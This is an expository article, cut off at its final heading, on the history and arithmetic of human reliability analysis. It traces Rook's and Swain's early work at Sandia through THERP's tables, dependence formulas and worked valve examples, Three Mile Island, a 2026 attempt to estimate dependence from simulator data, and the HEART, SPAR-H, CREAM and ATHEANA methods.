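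Q = 1 − (1 − F × P)ⁿ

To combine several classes, the analyst multiplies together the probabilities of escaping each one and subtracts the result from 1.

Rook applied this method to an electronic device with about 20 miniature vacuum tubes and six circuit boards, using errors seen during five weeks of production. Four of the 15 classes show how the numbers interact. The last column here is calculated by putting his inputs into the equation.

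| Error | P, per operation | F, chance of failure | n, operations per unit | Q, units that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash of solder | 0.001 | 0.08 | 596 | 4.7% |
| Component of the wrong value | 0.0002 | 1 | 213 | 4.2% |
| Solder joint left out | 0.00005 | 1 | 596 | 2.9% |
| Hole in the solder | 0.07 | 0.0001 | 596 | 0.4% |

Holes in the solder were by far the most common error, at about 40 per unit, but they caused few failures because a hole was almost always harmless. Ranking errors by count would have put holes first for correction. Missing joints were more than a thousand times rarer but caused about seven times as many failures.

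With all 15 classes included, Rook estimated that 16 percent of units would fail if nobody inspected them. (He read the individual values off a graph, and exact arithmetic gives nearly 18 percent.) He then proposed changes to the assembly work, including a holder that displayed the right parts in position for comparison. He also proposed placing a lamp behind the finished board, with a mask over the intended holes, so that light showed through wherever a joint was missing. Rook estimated the new failure rate at 7 percent, mostly from solder splashes and burns, which his changes did not address.

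The error rates in this calculation came from counts, some of them large. The rate for missing joints, for example, was based on 47,075 observations. But specialists estimated most of the values of F, and Rook predicted the improved error rates without running the new process. He offered the example mainly as an illustration and trusted the ranking of the most serious errors more than the totals.

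The equation also treats operations as independent, so it omits the correlation that Fitts had allowed for. If a tired worker makes several bad joints in the same unit, the errors are concentrated in fewer units, and fewer units fail than the equation predicts. But when two errors must coincide to cause harm, such as a worker's mistake and an inspector's oversight, multiplying their probabilities understates the danger if the same conditions make both errors likely.

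### From the factory to the flight line

Rook presented his method at a military operations research symposium early in 1962. In November he joined Alan Swain, also of Sandia, and James Altman of the American Institute for Research in a symposium called "Human Error Quantification" at the annual meeting of the Human Factors Society. Boring says the November meeting set an agenda for collecting data, and treats it as the first presentation of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain, however, identified Rook's earlier talk as the first account of the method.

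Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, extended the approach from assembly workers to military crews. He wrote that Sandia had used the same general procedure "as long as ten years ago" to estimate how much human error would degrade a nuclear weapon system. He cited an appendix on operational reliability in a secret Sandia study of the TX-12 bomb, dated May 1953. Sandia had therefore made a human reliability estimate nearly a decade before the symposium, although Swain gave none of its numbers.

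Real cases were classified, so Swain invented one in which a pilot has to receive and translate a code, sometimes on the ground and sometimes in the air. He estimated that human error would make the system fail between 1.3 and 3.8 times in 1,000. About a third of those failures came from circumstances he expected to arise only nine times in 1,000. In those circumstances, the pilot had at least a one in ten chance of receiving the code wrongly and about an even chance of getting no second attempt. Multiplying these probabilities (0.009 × 0.1 × 0.5) gives 0.00045, which is already about a third of the lower estimate. Swain said analysts at Sandia often found that unlikely events mattered more than they had expected, and that people tend to dismiss such events until someone calculates their effect.

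Sandia's specialists also sometimes found from the multiplication, to their surprise, that equipment that broke the accepted rules of good design would make little difference to the system's reliability. A human factors specialist relying only on those rules would have asked for a change.

Swain's error rates had a weaker basis than Rook's, because nobody had observed tens of thousands of pilots receiving codes. One of his main sources was a set of tables that Altman's institute had compiled from many published experiments. Psychologists objected to this practice because, as Boring recounts, prediction required analysts to apply data well beyond the setting that produced them.

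Swain shared much of the concern and urged "the utmost caution". Experimenters often make a task hard on purpose so that a few volunteers will produce enough errors to analyse. He thought error rates in real operations were often at least a hundred times lower. People at work also have other tasks competing for their attention, which may raise or lower the error rate, and laboratory stress is little like the stress of some operations.

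For its tables, the institute dealt with the gap by multiplying experimental error rates by about 0.008. This would reduce the 12 percent error rate of Jenkins's blindfolded pilots, who identified knobs by touch, to roughly one in 1,000. The lower figure may be reasonable for a rested pilot in a familiar cockpit, but the same factor cannot also be right for a pilot who is tired, frightened or busy with something else. The factor always lowers the estimate, although one of Swain's reasons for caution could raise the true rate. An error in the factor matters less when an analyst compares two designs for the same task, because the factor applies to both, than when the analyst checks whether a system meets a fixed limit.

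Swain claimed accuracy only to within a factor of five for tasks under normal stress and a factor of ten under high stress. He called for a large bank of error rates from factories, exercises and operational use.

### The Sandia Human Error Rate Bank

Sandia had already begun to build a bank of human error rates. It paid psychology graduate students at the University of New Mexico to search the literature for error rates in production work, and it gathered some 3,000 reprints on microfilm. It planned to convert the usable figures into one file, the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank. Rigby (1967) reported in *The Sandia Human Error Rate Bank (SHERB)* that the bank consisted of a few file cards in a small box and some rough notes, because more urgent work kept taking priority.

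The sample card that Rigby reproduced shows what a good entry looked like. Between January 1960 and August 1961, inspectors examined 12,587 electrical connectors in nuclear weapons and found 51 errors: 19 connectors had bent pins, 12 had missing parts, 11 had external damage and 9 were joined improperly. The error rate was therefore 0.004. The card also had spaces for the working conditions, the stress on the workers, and a rating of how well the figure would apply elsewhere.

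Fitts and Jones could not do this division for their survey of pilots. Rigby considered error figures essentially useless for prediction without a count of opportunities. Even a count of finished products might not be enough, because an analyst who knows the number of soldering errors per radio also needs to know how many joints each radio contains.

When the box held no suitable card, the analysts searched the literature briefly, worked something out on paper and did what Rigby called "a lot of soul searching". He conceded that the resulting predictions could be considerably wrong, but argued that engineers make decisions with numbers and that human error was too important to leave out of the calculations. He cited classified data from weapon drop tests in which human error caused four times as many mission failures as faulty components did.

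That is a good argument for including an estimate, but it does little to show whether a particular estimate is sound. Rigby also reported that usually "no one is really concerned with the accuracy of our figures", and that people accepted the figures as reasonable once an analyst had explained their basis. Such people were unlikely to press for the measurements that the bank lacked.

### Reactors and the valve at Three Mile Island

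In 1969 Swain met Jens Rasmussen, a specialist in human reliability at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, and discussed using THERP in nuclear power plants. Reactors posed much the same problem as weapons, because the accidents that mattered most were too rare to count.

The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of commercial reactors. Swain and his Sandia colleague Henry Guttmann did the human reliability analysis (HRA), which covered calibration, maintenance and selected control room tasks. A chapter in *Frontiers of Engineering* calls WASH-1400 the first widely available public guidance on HRA, though the public could order Swain's monograph from the Department of Commerce for $1.50 in 1963. The study printed only summaries of the human error analyses, and Swain and Guttmann later acknowledged that readers found it hard to see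 where the probabilities had come from.

They set out to write a fuller account. Swain (1978) reported in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* that, by September of that year, the two had been working on it for two years, so the handbook was well under way before the accident that made its subject urgent.

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open. Coolant escaped through it, and part of the core eventually melted. The valve's indicator in the control room showed the command that the control system had sent, not the valve's position. When the system ordered the valve to close, the indicator changed. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, according to *The start of modern human factors*.

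Unlike the broken artificial horizon that wartime pilots trusted, the indicator worked as its designers intended, and the operators read it correctly. Their mistake was to infer that the valve was shut when the light showed only that it had been ordered shut, and the panel's design invited that inference. An analyst who looked up the probability of misreading an indicator light would have found a small number, but it would have described a different error. A second operator checking the same light would have been poor protection, because he would have had the same reason to make the mistake. A sensor on the valve itself would have removed the need for the inference.

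After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made HRA a central part of its safety work, and nuclear industries in other countries adopted it widely. Swain and Guttmann issued their handbook as a draft for comment in October 1980. Minogue, the commission's director of research, dates the final report to August 1983 in *Research Information Letter No. 140*. The handbook sets out THERP in full, with tables of human error probabilities (HEPs) for tasks in a nuclear plant.

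### Swain's regret about the data

Engineers now had tables to consult, but the large data bank that Swain had asked for in 1963 still did not exist. In the 1980 draft, he and Guttmann admitted that the measurements from which they had extrapolated were "sometimes only marginally related" to the tasks. They called the need to rely on judgement "a regrettable state of affairs" and described the handbook as a first step towards a proper bank of data from nuclear plants. They also planned a companion volume that would reprint three collections of error data from the 1960s, including the institute's tables that Swain had used for his monograph. The collections were out of print, but they considered them still useful.

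Rasmussen, who reviewed the draft, compared such a handbook to a surgical manual for a ship's captain, which would help with a good deal but leave some cases that still needed a surgeon. Swain and Guttmann expected inexperienced analysts to underestimate human error, especially by overlooking how operators influence one another or by assuming that people always follow instructions. They also named tasks they had not studied, including refuelling and the use of computers and video displays.

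THERP was later used on nuclear weapons again. Bott (1995), in *A Human Reliability Analysis of a Nuclear Explosives Dismantlement*, describes how analysts from Los Alamos National Laboratory estimated the chance that technicians at the Pantex plant would make an error while taking a weapon apart. THERP's baseline was now average conditions in American commercial nuclear power plants, so the analysts had to judge how conditions in the weapons work compared. They watched the technicians, studied videotapes and tried many of the critical operations themselves. For skilled actions such as carrying components by hand, they mostly used error rates from the plant's records, but they relied on their own experience for a few actions that the records did not cover. They used THERP where people were following rules and no such records existed.

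## How a human error probability is calculated

THERP turns a written procedure into a probability of failure. The handbook supplies the models and numbers, and *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) gives the order in which to use them. An analyst defines the failure that matters, breaks the job into steps, lists the likely errors at each step and looks up the probability of each. The analyst then adjusts the probabilities for working conditions and for links between one error and the next, allows for the chance that somebody corrects an error in time, and passes the result to the team doing the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In practice, analysts repeat parts of this process as they learn more about the plant.

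Suppose a technician has finished maintenance on an emergency cooling pump and is following a long written procedure to return it to service. One step is to reopen a valve. If the technician skips it, the pump will start in an emergency but deliver no water. Assume that the technician skips the step with probability 0.003, and that a second person checking the work would miss the omission with probability 0.1. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, describe a similar error at Three Mile Island, where a backup cooling system was unavailable at first because people had failed to restore it.

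### From the failure to a list of errors

System analysts, the engineers who model the plant, first identify the components that matter for safety. The human reliability analyst then looks for human actions that could disable those components and lists the resulting human failure events. Boring and Gertman define such an event as the failure or unavailability of a component, system or function because of something a person did or did not do. In the example, the event is "valve left shut after maintenance". A technician who opens the valve but forgets to sign the form has made an error without causing this event.

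Analysts first give each event a deliberately pessimistic probability. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, suggest a value such as 0.5. If the plant's risk hardly changes even at that value, analysts don't need a more precise figure. In a typical reactor study, a few dozen events remain for detailed analysis.

For those events the analyst visits the plant and has an operator talk through the task, asking questions until the analyst could almost perform it. This reveals facts missing from the written procedure. At the plant in Bell and Swain's worked example, "verify" meant checking a valve and moving it if it was in the wrong position. The operators also said they knew the procedure for cooling the reactor so well that they would never look at it. The analyst therefore treated forgetting to start the cooldown as a single omission.

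The analyst then writes a task analysis, usually a table with a row for each action and columns for the equipment, its location, the signal that shows the action has worked, and the likely errors. The layout of the equipment largely determines which errors are likely. In the worked example, one valve was the only one in a stairwell, so nobody could confuse it with another. Four switches on a control panel had coloured tape around them, which made it unlikely that an operator would miss the whole group. But a similar switch sat beside the fourth, and Bell and Swain thought an operator might use three of the correct switches and that one.

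If the technician's valve stands alone and is clearly labeled, the analyst can leave out the error of choosing the wrong valve and keep the error of omission. Bell and Swain advise caution about such deletions, because an error that seems negligible may have a probability of one in a thousand, which can still matter in a nuclear plant. They prefer to keep a doubtful error in the calculation and see whether it changes the result.

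### The event tree

The analyst next draws the errors as a tree. Each action is a fork, with success on the left branch and failure on the right, and the forks run down the page in the order in which the actions happen. The probability on every branch after the first is conditional, meaning that it applies only if the events above it have happened. To find the probability of a path, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along it. If the checker's performance does not depend on the technician's, the example has three paths:

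| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Technician opens the valve | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Technician omits it, checker notices | 0.003 × 0.9 | 0.0027 |
| Technician omits it, checker misses it | 0.003 × 0.1 | 0.0003 |

Only the last path leaves the valve shut. If several paths ended in failure, the analyst would add their probabilities together.

A tree for a long procedure would soon have thousands of paths. Bell and Swain avoid this by following only the path on which every step succeeds and ending each error branch where the error occurs. The chance of at least one error is then 1 minus the product of the success probabilities, as in Rook's factory calculation.

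The result depends heavily on how the analyst divides the task into steps. Kelly and Boring warn that people often misapply THERP by looking up one probability for an entire task. Suppose ten items in the technician's procedure are essential and the chance of omitting each is 0.003. The chance of omitting at least one is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.03. An analyst who used 0.003 for the whole procedure would underestimate the chance of an omission by a factor of about ten.

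### Looking up the nominal probability

The final handbook has 27 tables of probabilities and adjustments. For an error of omission, the analyst chooses a table by the kind of instruction the person is following, such as a written procedure or a spoken order. For an error of commission, the choice depends on the equipment. These are some of the values that Bell and Swain took from the tables:

| Error | Nominal probability |
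|---|---|
| Omitting an item from a written procedure of more than ten items, with no provision for ticking items off | 0.01 |
| Misreading a value on a graph | 0.01 |
| Misreading a value on a chart recorder | 0.006 |
| Misreading a value on an analogue meter | 0.003 |
| Misreading a value on a digital display | 0.001 |
| Choosing the wrong control among similar ones that differ only in their labels | 0.003 |
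| Choosing the wrong control when the panel groups controls by function | 0.001 |

The 0.003 used for the technician is lower than the first entry, so it applies to a better procedure, such as one in which the technician ticks off each item. Using 0.01 instead would make every result for the valve a little over three times as high.

Tasks in a plant rarely match the table entries exactly. Bell and Swain tell the analyst to compare what the person has to do rather than how the equipment looks, because reading a dial is much the same task whether it shows pressure or flow. They also ask analysts to record the table and item behind every number, because so many entries have the same value that nobody could otherwise tell where a particular 0.003 came from.

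Each entry has an error factor that expresses its uncertainty. The analyst divides the tabulated probability by the error factor to get a lower bound and multiplies by it to get an upper bound. With an error factor of 3, the bounds for the technician's 0.003 are 0.001 and 0.009. Swain and Guttmann treated the tabulated value as the median of a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. The bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

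Because the curve is skewed, its mean is higher than its median, and a PRA generally needs the mean. The conversion is:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

For the technician, σ is 0.67 and the mean is about 0.0037. The correction is small here, but an error factor of 10 would make the mean about 2.7 times the median. An analyst who entered medians in the PRA would therefore understate the risk most for the errors whose probabilities are most uncertain.

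Bell and Swain say the bounds rest on judgement and are not confidence limits. Swain and Guttmann considered the probabilities themselves adequate for comparing arrangements of equipment and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants.

### Adjusting for the working conditions

The nominal values apply when the plant is running normally, the workers have at least six months' experience in their jobs, nobody is wearing protective clothing, and the light and noise are tolerable. If these conditions hold for the technician, 0.003 needs no adjustment.

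When conditions differ, the analyst changes the number in one of two ways. For a local problem, such as labels that are hard to read, the analyst raises the probability towards its upper bound, using judgement to decide how far. For conditions that affect the whole job, the analyst uses the handbook's multipliers. Moderately high stress doubles an experienced worker's error probability on step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five on "dynamic" tasks, which involve watching changing readings or keeping track of several things at once. Protective clothing doubles the probability again, because workers who are hot and uncomfortable want to finish quickly.

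If the technician had to reopen the valve during an emergency while wearing protective clothing, each condition would double the probability, raising it from 0.003 to 0.006 and then to 0.012. Bell and Swain double the probability twice in their own example and concede that some analysts may find this too pessimistic. Analysts can also mistakenly count one condition twice, for example by choosing the handbook's higher entry for procedures without boxes to tick and then raising the probability again because the boxes are missing.

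### Adjusting for dependence

So far the calculation has treated the checker's failure as unrelated to the technician's. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. Kelly and Boring describe two forms. In direct dependence, the outcome of the first task affects the second, for example when a mistake makes the next task harder or badly frightens the operator. In indirect dependence, some condition changes the relationship between the tasks. Stress, for example, may lead operators to defer to a supervisor when they would normally think for themselves. If stress only made everyone somewhat worse at every task, it would raise the error probabilities without creating dependence.

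THERP has five levels. N is the probability that the second action fails when taken alone, which for the checker is 0.1.

| Dependence | Probability that the second action fails after the first has failed | Checker misses the omission | Valve left shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.0004 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.229 | 0.0007 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.00165 |
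| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.003 |

Each formula for the middle levels is a weighted average of a failure probability of 1 and the ordinary failure probability. With high dependence, the checker is treated as though they follow the technician half the time and check properly the other half. With moderate dependence, the checker follows the technician one time in seven, and with low dependence, one time in 20.

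When N is 0.01 or less, Bell and Swain allow analysts to skip the formulas and use 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for the three middle levels of dependence. The restriction is important in this example because using 0.05 for the checker at low dependence would make the checker half as likely to err as one who worked independently, which is absurd.

Choosing the level of dependence is the hard part. Bell and Swain advise the analyst to decide first whether the two actions are unrelated or whether one failure guarantees the other. If neither is true, the analyst chooses low dependence for a case close to independence, high dependence for one close to certainty, and moderate dependence if it is hard to say. Two analysts could easily disagree, and choosing high instead of moderate would multiply the result for the valve by 2.4. SPAR-H, a later and simpler method that uses the same formulas, has firmer rules.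 Its worksheets treat a second failure by the same crew, soon afterwards and in the same place, as complete dependence, and a failure by another crew at a later time as low dependence. For the valve, complete dependence gives 0.003 and low dependence gives about 0.0004.

The formulas only cover cases in which one failure makes the next more likely. Sometimes a failure makes the next one less likely, as when a mistake sets off an alarm and the operator takes more care afterwards. The analyst then has to estimate the probability another way.

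### Why a second pair of eyes can be worth so little

If a checker catches nine omissions in ten and works independently of the person being checked, the risk of an uncorrected omission falls from 0.003 to 0.0003. With high dependence between the two, it falls only to 0.00165, which is still more than half the original risk.

Checkers seldom judge work independently. The checker knows the technician, expects the work to be right and may be reading from the same sheet with the same row of ticks. Bell and Swain describe a similar situation in a control room during an emergency. One operator works the panel while another gives instructions by telephone to a colleague elsewhere in the plant. The operator on the telephone is qualified to spot errors at the panel, but is busy and mostly trusts the panel operator. Bell and Swain judged that the operator on the telephone would catch about half of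 the errors. They also doubted that having many extra staff would help much, because people who work for the shift supervisor tend to follow the supervisor's thinking.

Improving the checker reduces the risk very little when dependence is high, because the probability of missing an omission cannot fall below one half, however good the checker is. If training cuts the checker's own failure probability from 0.1 to 0.01, the risk of a shut valve falls tenfold when the checker works independently. With high dependence, it falls only from 0.00165 to 0.00152, or about 8 percent. Reducing the dependence from high to moderate, with the original checker, cuts the risk by more than half.

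A plant manager could try to lower the dependence between the technician's work and the check by sending someone from another shift, who looks at the valve before seeing the technician's paperwork. Better still, the crew could run the pump and measure the flow, because a shut valve would stop the water even if everyone believed it was open. THERP has no measured value for the benefit of either change, so the analyst would have to judge how far it lowered the dependence.

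Adding checkers reduces the risk less than it would if their checks were independent. Under the SPAR-H rules, the third failure in a series has at least moderate dependence and the fourth at least high. If three people check the valve in turn, and the first check has moderate dependence on the technician's work, the risk of an uncaught error is 0.003 × 0.229 × 0.229 × 0.55, or about 0.00009. With three independent checkers, it would be 0.000003, nearly 30 times lower. The formulas also leave the technician's own error probability at 0.003, although a technician who knows that three people will check the work may take less care.

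### Recovery and the result for the whole plant

A check is one form of recovery, and an alarm or a routine inspection can be another. Bell and Swain advise analysts to save effort by leaving recovery out of the first calculation, which makes the failure probability too high. If the PRA shows that the accident sequence contributes little to the plant's risk even with this overestimate, analysts don't need to study how people might have caught the error. They add recovery only for the sequences that still look dangerous, and may add it one factor at a time.

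Their reactor example is set about an hour into a small coolant leak, when two operators in the control room are working through a long emergency procedure. The system analysts assumed that the crew had already diagnosed the leak correctly, so this part of the study left out a potentially large source of error. The task analysis identified 27 possible errors in the control room tasks. The system analysts decided that 16 would not cause the system to fail, and they set two aside for separate study because of what had happened at Three Mile Island, which left nine.

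One of the nine errors was misreading the pressure on a chart recorder. Its nominal probability was 0.006, and multiplying by five for stress on a dynamic task gave 0.03. Bell and Swain assumed high dependence between the two operators, so the second would miss the error with probability (1 + 0.03) ÷ 2, or 0.515. The chance of an uncorrected misreading was therefore 0.03 × 0.515, or about 0.015. Treating the other eight errors the same way gave the crew an 8.2 percent chance of failing.

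The assumption about dependence accounts for most of that figure. With the same inputs, one operator working alone would fail about 15 percent of the time, while two independent operators would leave an error uncorrected about 0.5 percent of the time. Assuming high dependence instead of none therefore makes the estimate about 17 times higher, a bigger change than any of the stress multipliers could produce.

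Bell and Swain then added one recovery factor. When the level in a water tank falls to six feet, the operators have to switch the pumps to another source, and an alarm sounds in case they have stopped watching the tank. Bell and Swain assumed that ten alarms would be sounding by then and took from the handbook a 5 percent chance that an operator would fail to respond to any one of them. The alarm reduced the crew's failure probability only from 8.2 to 7.3 percent, because it protected against just one of the nine errors.

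Changing the displays lowered the estimate more. The two largest contributors were misreading the chart recorder and misreading a graph of pressure against temperature. With a digital meter in place of the recorder and a more readable graph, the estimate fell to 4.2 percent. An analyst can make this kind of comparison, called a sensitivity analysis, before anyone spends money on the panel, and the comparison is probably more trustworthy than the 4.2 percent figure.

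Finally, the analyst gives the system analysts the trees, the task tables and a list of assumptions, so that they do not use the numbers for situations the analysis did not cover. In the PRA, "valve left shut" becomes one of several ways the pump can fail to deliver water, alongside mechanical faults.

Dependence matters at this stage too. Suppose the plant has two emergency pumps and needs only one. If the probability of leaving each valve shut is 0.00165 and the errors are independent, the chance of losing both pumps this way is about 3 in a million. If the same pair of workers service both pumps on the same day with the same procedure, and the dependence is high, the chance is about 8 in 10,000, roughly 300 times greater. A diagram of two separate pumps would not show an engineer that link, so Bell and Swain ask the human reliability analyst to point out any dependence between tasks on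 different equipment.

### The missing basis for the dependence values

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that Swain and Guttmann assigned the influential fractions in the dependence formulas without a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising the values when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Researchers have proposed alternatives, but none has replaced the original formulas.

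Yang and Park wrote their paper for PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety held in Pittsburgh in July 2026. They first rewrote the five formulas as one:

probability of second failure = a + (1 − a) × N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which THERP sets at 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 percent. If researchers watch many people attempt two tasks in a row, they can work backwards to find a. Let c be the share of people who failed the second task among those who had failed the first. Then:

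a = (c − N) ÷ (1 − N)

If c is lower than N, Yang and Park set a to zero.

Yang and Park took their data from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory in which 36 students and 36 professional operators ran simplified reactor simulators. They used only the students' data, because the professionals seldom made errors on such simple equipment. The students raised a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent power, and Yang and Park picked out 11 important actions from the procedure. They published estimates for eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 runs for each pair. The estimates ranged from 20 to 100 percent.

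The experiment was too small to show that THERP's low and moderate levels are too optimistic, even though all eight estimates are above 14.3 percent. For each pair of actions, no more than about five students failed the first. If one of five also failed the second, the estimate would be 20 percent, and the only possible lower estimate would be zero. One of the estimates of 100 percent depends on a single student who failed both actions. An estimate of 50 percent comes from two students who failed the first action, one of whom also failed the second. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for one failure in two attempts runs from about 1 to 99 percent.

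The choice of N, the independent failure rate, is a further problem. Yang and Park reasoned that they could not measure it from the same data because earlier actions had already influenced every failure they saw. They used 0.001, the SPAR-H value for an ordinary action, but the students failed far more often than that. In one pair, the second action failed 33 percent of the time overall, and the estimated dependence was 53 percent. Replacing 0.001 with 0.33 in the formula lowers the estimate to 30 percent. The true figure may lie between the two, but using 0.001 counts almost all of the students' ordinary difficulty with the task as dependence. The published rates for that pair also imply 3.75 failures of the first action in 15 runs, so the rates probably come from different numbers of students.

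Yang and Park also looked for conditions that predict dependence by recording whether the two actions in each pair were the same or different in six respects and fitting a regression. Dependence was lower when the actions took place in different areas of the display, were different types of task or involved different types of error. It was higher when the actions called for different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest this may be because diagnosing a problem and acting on the diagnosis are parts of one task. Whether the two steps were on the same page of the procedure made no clear difference. The regression explains 36.5 percent of the variation between pairs. Eleven actions can form at most 55 pairs, and many of those pairs share an action and the same students' failures, so they are not the independent observations that an ordinary regression requires.

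Yang and Park do not give revised values for the five levels. They call their analysis preliminary, are adding data, and have not yet settled whether five levels are too many. They have shown that researchers can estimate dependence from simulator records, but they would need many more failures to replace the numbers in the handbook. By a standard sample-size calculation, distinguishing 5 percent dependence from 14 percent would take about 60 failures of the first action. If students fail that action one time in eight, observing 60 failures would take nearly 500 runs for a single pair of actions.

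## Methods that add context and thinking to the estimate

THERP is better at modeling a technician who skips a step than a crew that confidently diagnoses the wrong fault. The handbook estimates the chance that a crew will fail to diagnose an event in the time it has, but gives little help in predicting what people will do once they believe something false. Bell and Swain's worked example avoided the problem by starting from a correct diagnosis.

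The operators at Three Mile Island started from a wrong picture of the plant. Besides the misleading valve light, they saw a high water level in one vessel, which suggested that the cooling system was too full when it was actually losing water. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling pumps. They did this deliberately rather than by forgetting a step, and it would have made sense if their picture had been right.

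In *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis* (1995), Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues complained that risk studies of nuclear plants still covered mainly errors of omission. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and later events at American plants such as Prairie Island, had involved errors of commission, in which people started the trouble or made it worse. Analysts left such errors out largely because their methods gave no guidance on finding them.

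### Multiplying by the conditions: HEART and SPAR-H

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. Williams presented in 1986, replaces THERP's long list of steps with a choice among nine generic types of task. Each type has a nominal error probability. The analyst then consults a list of 38 "error-producing conditions", HEART's name for performance shaping factors (PSFs), with multipliers from 1.02 to 17. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

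HEP = nominal × [(m₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

Here m is the multiplier for a condition, and p is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how far that condition applies. If p is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition has no effect.

Suppose a technician who has to reopen a valve has a nominal error probability of 0.003. The job is somewhat unfamiliar, so the analyst applies the largest multiplier, 17, at 30 percent strength, which gives (17 − 1) × 0.3 + 1, or 5.8. A second condition, with a multiplier of 4, applies at half strength and gives 2.5. The resulting error probability is 0.003 × 5.8 × 2.5, or about 0.04. With both conditions at full strength it would be about 0.2, and a third condition with a multiplier of 5 would push it just above 1, the maximum for a probability. HEART's developer told Baweja and colleagues that such a result generally indicates a serious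 problem with the task, and that finding the most influential conditions matters more than precise numbers.

HEART's conditions only make errors more likely. The team that developed a later version for nuclear plants spent a couple of years trying to give credit for conditions that improve performance, but found no consistent benefit. They called this the John Wayne effect, because a risk assessment can't assume that someone like John Wayne will be on shift.

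SPAR-H, published in 2005, has only two nominal values, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking, from interpreting a complicated set of alarms to simply deciding to act. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out, because few events in a plant involve action without thought. The analyst multiplies each nominal value by the numbers for eight PSFs, including available time, stress and procedures, and then combines the two results.

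Take a crew with a misleading instrument, high stress and a moderately complex problem. The SPAR-H multipliers are 50, 2 and 2, or 200 in total, so the diagnosis would have an error probability of 0.01 × 200, or 2. For such cases SPAR-H has a correction, in which M is the combined multiplier:

HEP = (nominal × M) ÷ [nominal × (M − 1) + 1]

This gives 2 ÷ 2.99, or 0.67. The formula in effect multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. Odds have no upper limit, so the probability can approach 1 but never exceed it.

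Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only when the uncorrected result would exceed 1, so the estimate drops suddenly at that point. A combined multiplier of 99 gives a diagnosis error probability of 0.99 without the correction, while a multiplier of 101 gives about 0.5 with it. Slightly worse conditions therefore appear to halve the risk. Applying the correction to every multiplier would remove the drop but would also lower many other estimates. For instance, a multiplier of 50 would give 0.34 instead of 0.5.

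### CREAM and the degree of control

Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), from 1998, starts with the situation in which a person works. The analyst rates nine conditions, including training, the number of simultaneous goals and the time of day, then counts how many improve performance and how many reduce it. A table converts the counts into one of four modes of control. In strategic control, a person has time to plan ahead. In tactical control they follow a known procedure, in opportunistic control they respond to whatever stands out at the moment, and in scrambled control their next action is close to guesswork.

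In CREAM's basic version, each control mode has a range of error probabilities. The range is 0.001 to 0.1 for tactical control and 0.1 to 1 for scrambled control. These ranges are too wide for comparing two similar control panels, but they would distinguish a crew that is coping from one that has lost control. The extended version adds 13 specific failures of observation, interpretation, planning and execution, each with its own nominal probability, which the analyst adjusts for the conditions.

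CREAM also has rules for conditions that affect each other. Working conditions, for example, depend on five others, including available time and training. If at least four of those five reduce performance, the analyst should consider marking down working conditions too. Baweja and colleagues describe CREAM in one place as the exception that links its factors and in another as treating them independently. Both descriptions are partly right, because the rules link the conditions while the analyst rates them, but the extended calculation then multiplies their effects as though they were independent.

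The researcher interviewed about CREAM had stopped using error probabilities and preferred to ask what makes a job difficult. The researcher also pointed out that available time is partly psychological, since people who think they have little time hurry even when they have plenty.

### ATHEANA and the error-forcing context

The work of Barriere and colleagues led to A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in the following years. An ATHEANA analyst looks for an error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and PSFs that makes a particular wrong action likely. For a given accident sequence, the calculation is:

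P(human failure) = P(error-forcing context) × P(unsafe act in that context)

If several contexts could lead to the same failure, the analyst adds their contributions.

At Three Mile Island, the stuck valve, its light and the water level formed such a context. Suppose a context like this arises in 2 percent of leaks and half the crews facing it would cut back the cooling. It then adds 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, to the probability of failure per leak. If crews make the same error in only one in 1,000 of the other leaks, those add 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.001. With these invented figures, 2 percent of leaks account for about 91 percent of the failures.

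The split also changes which remedy looks best. Training that halves the error rate in ordinary leaks would reduce the total only from 0.011 to 0.0105. A sensor on the valve that made the misleading context ten times rarer would reduce the total to 0.002. An analyst who looked only at average conditions would have no reason to prefer the sensor.

Both probabilities are hard to obtain. Engineers may have failure rates for valves and sensors, but nobody has watched hundreds of crews in each unusual combination of faults, so experts usually use their judgement to estimate the chance of the unsafe act. Searching for contexts is also laborious and can miss any that nobody imagines.

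### IDHEAS and the five ways a task can fail

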